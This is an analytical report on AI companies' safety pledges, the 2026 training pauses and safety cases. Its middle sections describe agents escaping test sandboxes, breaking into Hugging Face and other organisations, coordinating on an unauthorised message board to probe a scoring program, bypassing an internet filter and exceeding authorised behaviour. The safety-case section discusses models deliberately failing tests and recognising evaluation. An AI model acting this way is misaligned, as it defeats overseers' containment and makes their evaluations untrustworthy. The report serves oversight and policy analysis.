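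The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored lowest at 13%. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
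| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Applying AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score overstates the industry's performance because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and therefore passed automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

The bottom row has two averages because the paper gives two different scores for Palantir on weight security. Its text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored 0%, but its chart shows 100%. The average is 17% with the first score and 23% with the second, and security is the weakest commitment in both cases.

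### What a compliance score can show

Only one of the eight commitments, public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A zero on any of the others means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a score of 53% doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. A company could guard its weights very well and sensibly say nothing about it. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each security indicator was met publicly by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

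Other scores may be too generous. The companies committed "generally" to protecting children, advancing privacy and advancing safety research, and this wording is so broad that Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step. Meta received its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

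The companies' own claims of success are of little help in judging whether they kept their commitments. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for that, because they were looking for companies to share non-public information with each other and with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because their agreements gave a US government institute access to their models.

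It's also hard to tell whether the pledges changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, although both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better, in which case its higher scores may partly reflect what those companies were already doing.

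OpenAI passed the indicator for advancing AI safety research in a study that covers evidence up to the end of 2024, the year the company closed its Superalignment team. The pass was fair, since OpenAI did publish safety research, and so was the scandal over its compute pledge. But the research promise was vague and the compute pledge included a number, and other companies will have noticed that vague promises are safer to make.

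### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were closer to an if-then commitment. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It would go ahead only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds, and it would not develop or release the model at all if no safeguards could achieve that.

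They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Anyone could check this part, and the result is easy to state. Of the twelve frameworks that METR counted in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, ten belonged to companies on the original list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two came from Magic and Nvidia, which weren't among the sixteen. At most ten of the sixteen can therefore have met the deadline, and IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu did not. (GovAI's count was one higher, so the exact number depends a little on what qualifies.)

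A success rate of about 60% is poor for a promise to publish a document, but the deadline probably helped. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all have frameworks dated February 2025, the month of the deadline, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model has no end date and makes no exception for what competitors do. Some signatories have since written policies that are in tension with it. Anthropic promised in Seoul not to build a model if it couldn't show that it had contained the risk. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, it has no duty to delay a highly capable model in that situation if it can't tell how close its rivals are. OpenAI's competitor clause raises the same difficulty.

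Neither company has necessarily broken the Seoul promise. It is strict about what a company does above its risk thresholds, but each signatory sets its own thresholds and can revise them. If Anthropic decides that the tolerable level of risk depends on how much risk its competitors are already creating, a model that adds little to that risk stays below the threshold. Signatories agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, but the Seoul text doesn't give anyone the power to reject the explanation.

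### The accord of September 2026

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and the heads of several companies called for a slower pace, the White House obtained another set of promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord fits on a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

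The accord has four layers. Each company will use internal controls to monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to keep the models from getting into computer systems they shouldn't. An internal team will check that these controls work and that any problems get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from both and make sure the company deals with what they find.

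The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Asked about bad actors, Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which usually pursues companies that mislead the public. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would do. What would follow is unclear, though, because Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse.

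The four layers set out who will watch the models but not which findings would require a company to hold one back. Suppose an auditor discovers that a company's monitoring misses one in five of a model's attempts to break into other systems. The auditor tells the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes the problem. Under the four layers, the company could keep training and selling the model in the meantime, and it would have no deadline for the fix. The Seoul promise, despite its faults, did include a point at which work stops.

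Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology said in an interview that outside evaluation would change how companies behave only if it came with measurement standards, ways to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, a requirement to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The accord makes a decent attempt at dividing responsibilities, and it asks companies to fix deficiencies, though it doesn't require this. But the reports go to the company's own board. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is also no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will develop the standards themselves in regular meetings.

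The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials from the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on implementation dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance.

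The dates are a real improvement because they make it possible to tell when a pledge has been missed, but their order is a little strange. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may have nothing agreed to audit against at first. The board committees are due to review compliance by the same day the standards are due, so a committee that meets early will be reviewing compliance with unfinished standards. OpenAI may already have done what the auditor deadline requires, since METR and three other organisations are assessing its models from the inside. There is no common definition of an auditor, so the company can probably decide for itself whether these organisations qualify.

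### Can anyone show that a pledge was broken?

None of these pledges has a full failure condition, which would state when the company would stop keeping the pledge and allow outsiders to check. But some are much easier to test than others.

| Promise | When it ends or falls due | What would prove a breach | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of compute | July 2027 | Too little spent on aligning superintelligence by then | OpenAI |
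| OpenAI's Charter clause | No date | Competing on after the trigger | Everyone sees the competing, but OpenAI judges the trigger |
| White House commitments, 2023 | When regulation covers the same issues | Undefined for most of them | Mostly the companies |
| Seoul, publishing a framework | February 2025 | No framework | Anyone |
| Seoul, holding back a model | No date | Going ahead above the company's own threshold | Mostly the company |
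| 2026 accord, hiring an auditor | 31 December 2026 | No auditor | Anyone, if companies must name theirs |

A pledge can therefore be visibly broken even if it contains no failure condition. It needs a specific action, a date, and a result that outsiders can observe. The Seoul deadline had all three, so the companies without a framework clearly missed it.

A failure condition also helps people tell a broken promise from a justified change of plan. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety that relied much more on testing the models under development than on theories about future ones. Perhaps they had honestly concluded that a fifth of the July 2023 compute was too much to devote to the original problem. OpenAI could have written in 2023 that, if its research priorities changed, it would redirect the compute and publish how much it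 had used and why it was stopping. People could then have judged that decision on its merits. Without such a clause, the company had no honourable way to abandon the pledge, and it ended up insisting that it had not done so.

Most of these disputes also depend on who has to prove what. Critics of OpenAI have to show that it withheld the compute, using figures that only OpenAI has. Wang and colleagues would reverse this burden by having each pledge specify what evidence counts as completion and requiring companies to report what they have done, for instance after six months. A company that published nothing by the due date would then have broken its promise, and no one would need leaked information to show it.

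Companies might respond by signing fewer pledges, because a pledge they can visibly fail is riskier to make. The White House might have got fewer than fifteen signatures in 2023 if each had come with a reporting date. That would have been a smaller loss than it sounds, because the signatures it did get tell us so little. The signatories of the 2026 accord have since accepted dates and none has withdrawn, which suggests that companies will tolerate more precision than governments have usually asked for.

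## The training pauses of 2026 and their conditions for restarting

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their most valuable work for safety reasons. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause six months before the first of these stops, and OpenAI's written duty to halt only partly explains its pauses. These events are therefore the best evidence so far on whether companies will pause without a written promise.

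### The break-in at Hugging Face

The pauses followed a hacking test that went wrong in July. OpenAI was testing agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, in environments that should have been sealed off. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

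Other companies then found similar problems. Anthropic went through 141,000 test runs and reported that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins, though Google did so only after the Wall Street Journal had asked.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down because of the incident and because AI had begun to speed up AI research. The break-in did little harm, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with better skills could take over the whole internet. He thought every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

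Safety frameworks weren't really written for agents that stray from the task they were given. None of the three kinds of capability that OpenAI tracks covers this problem.

### OpenAI's August pauses and the Critical level

OpenAI stopped some work on its Astra model in early August, when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. On 18 August it disclosed a wider pause. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run of this kind. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the slowdown to the model that had escaped its sandbox. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

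Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. That rating triggers the company's duty to halt development. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, four days after restarting the large run, and began releasing the model two days later. On a strict reading, the duty therefore didn't apply until after the pause had ended.

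This is partly to OpenAI's credit, because it didn't wait for a clear result. But OpenAI released Astra despite the classification, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and limited the full abilities to a small group of testers. The Critical level affected how OpenAI worked on Astra and who could use all of it, but not whether the work went ahead.

### The wider pause in September

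Altman would have preferred to stop together with his rivals, and he told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with them, though agreement looked hard to reach (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Amodei's essay came out the next day, 12 September. It linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter with the same aim, and within nine hours Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed a slower pace. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

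OpenAI stopped alone about a week later. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI ended that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both accounts may be right, since TechCrunch attributed the pause to a series of incidents, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026).

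This pause was the broadest of the year, and OpenAI's framework gives some support for it. Astra was by then officially Critical, so the framework required adequate safeguards during its development. An agent getting past an internet filter is decent evidence that the safeguards are inadequate. But OpenAI has described the pause as time for safety and security work, not as something its framework required.

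OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It has since restricted its experimental systems' internet access and built an emergency stop called Control Room, according to the Russian outlet Nakanune (2026). By 30 November Altman and Brockman were writing about the pause in the past tense. That suggests it is over, though it isn't clear when it ended or what convinced OpenAI that the new safeguards were good enough.

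OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. KTVU's list of incidents, from the end of November, includes the halt but no later release. OpenAI's statement doesn't specify how much unauthorised behaviour is too much, so it gives outsiders no basis for predicting when the model will come out or for objecting that it came out too soon.

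### Anthropic's two slowdowns

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported at the start of September that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal a pause. The company had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said the pause covered its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Anthropic also halted hacking tests run by outside firms. No capability threshold triggered either measure.

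Anthropic's other slowdown concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model gets its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement of 30 November. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had, so it delayed the start of pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Amodei insisted that no incident, or suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. But only two months earlier he had cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for slowing down, so it presumably had some influence on the decision.

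Anthropic's declaration on 10 November that it had crossed its threshold for dramatically faster AI research was not the formal trigger for this delay, because management had chosen the delay at least two weeks earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile but careful critique, points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October already disclosed a decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month".

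Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that during the pause Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 to follow. The company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. Before adopting a major new training technique, it now assesses whether the technique would make models harder to monitor. But these mostly measure effort. The number of fixes doesn't show how many security issues remain, or whether a well-funded thief could still steal the model weights.

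Alongside the training delay, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), this pause will last until the company is better at flagging misuse.

| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Condition for restarting | Who judges | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early August | Possible Critical hacking ability in Astra | Astra work below stricter security requirements | Meeting those requirements | OpenAI | Astra released from 3 September |
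| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning for release; largest planned run | Tighter isolation, monitoring and alignment, announced with the pause | OpenAI | Ended after two weeks; large run restarted 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins during its own tests | Higher-risk training environments; outside hacking tests | Unclear | Anthropic | Training pause ended after several weeks |
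| OpenAI, September | Agents evading internet limits | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI | Apparently over |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Public release | A better balance of capability and behaviour | OpenAI | October release cancelled |
| Anthropic, pretraining | A higher internal standard | Next frontier model; smaller research continues | Satisfaction with security and alignment | Anthropic | In force until January at least |
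| Anthropic, general release | Weak detection of misuse | New frontier models | Better detection | Anthropic | In force |

People outside Anthropic never saw the original November date, as Tech Trenches complains, and they won't see when pretraining begins. Tech Trenches concedes that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic is still the only source for both the plan and the delay.

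Outside evaluators could fix much of this. Both companies have promised them access like an employee's, which would let them see when a run starts and what the company knew that day. thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that so far the promise "has not entirely survived contact with reality", partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Evaluators would also need a condition they could check. Anthropic could make "satisfied" checkable by, for example, promising not to begin training until a hired team had tried for a month to steal a decoy set of weights and failed.

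### What would lengthen the delay, or end the company's work

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

Amodei also gives a more drastic condition, though only in brackets. He rejects a pause in AI development because authoritarian states must not get there first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes AI can be built safely. "If we ever came to believe differently," he adds, "we would stop". Very few firms have published a failure condition that covers the whole company, as this one does. But thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes safe AI is possible, or of how Anthropic would discover that it isn't.

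The bracket is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the sentence. If Anthropic concluded that nobody can build advanced AI safely, China might still be trying, and Anthropic couldn't prevent that by stopping alone. That is very close to Anthropic's own argument for dropping its pause commitment. Either that argument has an exception for the worst case or the promise to stop does, and Amodei doesn't say which. He could clear up some of this by answering thezvi's question about whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country took part.

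Amodei wrote in the September essay that if rivals don't follow, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point the Chinese projects would pull ahead. In November he put this lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A lead of that length would cover roughly four to eight six-week delays if Chinese developers kept up their pace and nothing else changed.

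However, he estimated in the September essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could let researchers greatly reduce the risk. The lead is at most about a year, so by his own figures, slowing down within democracies would provide about a year at best, and probably less. The rest has to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead, which is presumably one reason he wants to keep the controls on chip exports. He doesn't say what Anthropic would do if neither worked.

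In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the true requirement is many years. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, development would resume, as slowly as possible without losing. This plan may not work, and "seems determined" leaves a lot to judgement, but it specifies what would end the pause and what would come next, which Anthropic's doesn't.

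Governments may not follow either. Amodei wants Congress to let regulators block dangerous training runs and releases, and to stop companies from using a much more capable new model to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic now observes a 14-day version of that restriction on new models, with safety work exempt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents this and several other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also argues that self-regulation isn't enough, since a single noncompliant company could endanger the public. If no law passes, Anthropic can end the experiments, and it hasn't promised to explain why.

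### OpenAI's movable ceiling

Altman and Brockman published their essay a few hours after Amodei's. They propose limits on how far AI may surpass people, and want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. To cross the first, developers would have to show that people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI finds this monitoring harder as models improve.

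OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* also contains a stopping condition. The company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this condition has no competitor clause, unlike OpenAI's framework. But it is hard to imagine OpenAI's leaders ever agreeing that they were surrendering control of the future. A company can sincerely hold this position for years without it affecting any particular training run.

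The thresholds are undefined, which makes them less practical. OpenAI suggests basing them on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number means better predictions.

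OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second problem is a serious gap in a safety limit, because a company could make a model far more capable by teaching it to reason for longer, without changing its perplexity or exceeding the limit. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from internal code.

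In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that the limits can rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable. He didn't mention lowering them, which would matter if monitoring worked less well than expected.

In its essay, OpenAI cites its September pause as a reason for common standards. It paused at "real competitive cost" without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable rules. That sounds like a warning that it might not pause again, although OpenAI doesn't say this. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay doesn't specify who would verify the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. The essay also doesn't explain what part governments would play, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on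 superintelligence* (2026).

### Can companies do without the promise?

These months lend a good deal of support to the view that written pause commitments are overrated. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February and still delayed its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI stopped nearly all work on its best models in September, which is probably more than its framework required. Both companies responded to a danger that no threshold covered, and managers who felt bound to pause only when a threshold was crossed might have carried on.

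The six-week delay also looks like a real setback. Amodei called it very substantial in an industry where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead over its closest rival were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, a six-week delay now means as much lost progress as a twelve-week delay did then.

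A longer delay came before any of the summer's incidents. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. The delay began in the same month that the company abandoned its pause commitment. It is the best evidence that a company can hold back without having promised to, though outsiders have only Anthropic's later account of it.

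Most of the pauses were short, and much other work continued. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the pretraining delay and will recover some of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay. Product releases also continued. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after it restarted its large training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace, and two more frontier models on 9 November. Both companies said they meant to moderate the pace, not stop, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

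The circumstances were also unusually favorable. The public was alarmed, legislators were threatening to act, and the heads of the main rivals had just endorsed slowing down. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay. Some of that rise came from index funds that had to buy the stock that day, so it isn't a clean measure of what investors thought of the delay, but they clearly didn't punish the company for it.

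A rival pulling ahead would be a much harder test, and Anthropic has faced only a mild version of it. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, and says the latest ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic has kept to its delay anyway, which counts in its favour, but Google's releases don't amount to a decisive lead, and Anthropic expects to be training again within weeks.

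On balance, the pauses show that companies will stop voluntarily after an embarrassing and widely known failure, which wasn't obvious a year ago. They are weaker evidence about the case that pause commitments are mainly for, in which a company finds something dangerous in its own tests, nobody outside knows, and a competitor is about to launch. OpenAI's caution over Astra in early August comes closest to that case, but it came only a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

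Anthropic could make the January restart more informative than the earlier ones by publishing its standard for security and alignment before pretraining begins and letting METR report whether it had met that standard. Outsiders could then tell whether the work was finished or the delay had just run out. Otherwise, they'll know only that Anthropic was satisfied.

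## Safety cases, which list the ways their own argument could be wrong

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a model that is harmless on a sealed-off computer may be dangerous with internet access. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a model as well as deploying it, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. In a safety case for development, Anthropic, for example, would have to write down why it was satisfied that it could begin training its next model, and what would change its mind.

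A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, an argument that connects them, and the assumptions the argument depends on. Suppose a developer claims that nobody will steal its model's weights in the next six months. Its evidence is that a hired team tried for a month and failed. It argues that the team was at least as skilled as any likely thief, and it assumes that no employee will help a thief. If an employee does help, the thief may succeed even though the developer reported the test accurately.

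Other safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades, especially in Britain. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore platforms submit safety cases to a regulator. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) cites research on their use in six British industries.

Safety cases are attractive for AI mainly because they put the burden of proof on the developer. Under an if-then commitment, the developer can carry on until a test finds a dangerous capability, so it benefits from a poor test. In a safety case, a poor test leaves a gap in the argument, and the developer isn't supposed to go ahead until it has filled that gap.

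### Failure modes and effects analysis

Clymer and colleagues modelled their method on older techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from American military engineering in the late 1940s. Engineers list the ways each component of a system could fail and trace how each failure would affect the rest of the system. They often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to notice in time, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

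Here is a small example for a sealed-off environment in which a developer trains AI agents. The scores are invented.

| Component | Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Hard to notice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet filter | Lets a connection through | An agent reaches outside systems | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Monitoring program | Misses an attempted break-in | Nobody gets an alert | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |
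| Person on call | Sleeps through an alert | The run continues | 7 | 2 | 2 | 28 |

The monitoring program ranks highest, mostly because people wouldn't notice if it failed. But engineers who consider one failure at a time can miss combinations, such as a filter failing while the person on call is asleep.

Clymer and colleagues adapted this approach to AI in six steps. First, the developer describes everything it wants to deploy, including the models, the software around them and the people who oversee them, and the setting it will all operate in. Second, it replaces the vague claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the server. Third, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that firms allowed to retrain the model will follow the terms of service.

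Since a large deployment can involve millions of copies of a model, the developer divides it into subsystems, such as one agent and the program that monitors it. The developer works out how each subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome on its own, and argues that this is improbable enough. Finally, the developer looks for ways in which several subsystems could cause the outcome together, which an ordinary FMEA can miss. At this step, a developer might have asked what 1,200 supposedly isolated agents could do with a shared message board.

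The developer can also give each claim a probability and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate. Clymer and colleagues suggest, as an example, keeping the chance of a catastrophe during the deployment period below 0.1%, with lower limits for worse catastrophes.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer might use into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to cause one, and relies on restrictions and monitoring to prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer tries to show that the model reliably behaves as intended even when it could do harm. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved at least as credible as human experts. Clymer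 and colleagues expect developers to move through the four in roughly that order as models improve. They also rated sixteen specific arguments for practicality, maximum strength and how well they would work for very powerful models, and none got full marks on all three.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Engineers took the word from philosophy.

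In the theft example, someone might find the weights for sale online, which would defeat the claim however good the evidence looked. Or it might turn out that the hired team never tried to get in through the office network, which would make the evidence weaker than the developer thought. A critic could also accept the test but point out that a foreign intelligence service can keep trying for years, so the team's failure over one month doesn't support the conclusion. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A developer can fix a badly run test by running it again, but repeating a one-month test doesn't reveal much about an attacker who has three years.

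The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence or by changing the system. It can also accept the defeater as residual risk, but then it must acknowledge that the doubt remains, estimate how much it matters and explain why the risk is tolerable. Otherwise the defeater stays open. A developer under pressure will be tempted to relabel open defeaters as accepted ones. Reviewers can guard against this by asking for the estimate, because without even a rough idea of how likely a problem is, the developer has no good grounds for calling it tolerable.

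### A claim about hacking

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and makes an inability argument, claiming that the model can't complete a long attack on a company's network unaided. The developer's evidence is that the model failed all ten attempts in testing.

Ten attempts are too few to show that a model rarely succeeds. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence, the testers would need about 300 straight failures. Even a low success rate matters, because attackers can try again. With a 5% chance per attempt, at least one of twenty independent attempts would succeed 64% of the time. The developer can answer this defeater fairly easily by running more tests.

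A safety case could also be wrong because the testers didn't get the model to perform as well as it can. Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning, here meaning training the model on examples of people doing the task, as the best available check. If the model still fails afterwards, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least by the methods in the examples. But attackers may build better scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan and use tools, and testers probably won't find the best version. The developer could accept this remaining risk if it watches for advances in scaffolding and repeats the tests when they appear.

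The model may also have failed on purpose. Fine-tuning helps here too, because it pushes the model to imitate successful attacks, but it helps less if the model knows an attack that none of the human experts demonstrated. Good behaviour in other tests offers little reassurance, since models can often tell that they are being tested. Without a reliable way to detect deliberate failure, the developer should probably treat this defeater as unresolved. It should then add monitoring that would catch the model if it were more capable than it seemed, rather than rely on inability alone.

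The last doubt is about later versions of the model, which today's tests cannot resolve. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a long network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a version saved later in the model's training succeeded in 6 of 10.

The April result was enough to refute any claim that this model couldn't do it. A developer could still have used a weaker claim, that the model fails more often than it succeeds, to justify lighter monitoring. That claim had some support in April but none in May, for a model with the same name.

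The samples are so small that a gap at least this wide would appear about 37% of the time even if the two versions were equally capable, so the results don't prove that the newer checkpoint was better. But the developer can't use that as a defence, because it has to show that the model usually fails, and the model succeeded in six of ten attempts.

A safety case therefore needs an expiry condition. In this example, the developer could limit the case to the checkpoint it tested and the tools the testers used. The case would lapse after 60 days, after any further training, or as soon as anyone reported a completed attack. The developer would then have to treat the model as capable of the attack until it made a new case. Outsiders could check the date without access to the company, and the case could lapse without anyone agreeing that the model had become dangerous.

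Clymer and colleagues similarly propose safety cases that cover a fixed period. The developer would need a new assessment to extend that period, much as a nuclear plant operator has to renew its licence. Auditors would also keep checking whether the case still holds, and certification would end immediately if new evidence invalidated it.

A safety case could also expire earlier, when a model gains a skill that the attack requires but that isn't dangerous alone. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, calls these skills precursory capabilities and suggests using them as warning thresholds before the dangerous one. Pistillo also wants safety frameworks to require safety cases at set milestones, and developers to update their safeguards and frameworks based on the results. Most amendment procedures lack a trigger, and these results would supply one.

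### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI published guidelines for its own version of safety cases on 28 September 2026, while it had paused most work on its best models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of those used in aviation or nuclear power.

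The technical part covers alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should review their training data and tune their graders (the programs that score a model's work) to penalise cheating. They should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and have saved versions of the model attack the environment meant to contain it. They should also measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. That would make one of the hardest defeaters in the hacking example a stated failure condition, although OpenAI would still have to choose a level.

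Once the training team has written its safety case, a different staff member writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving an independent view of the risk. The team has to respond. This is a form of premortem. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes this process and adds that the leader in charge of a run answers for its safety case in performance reviews.

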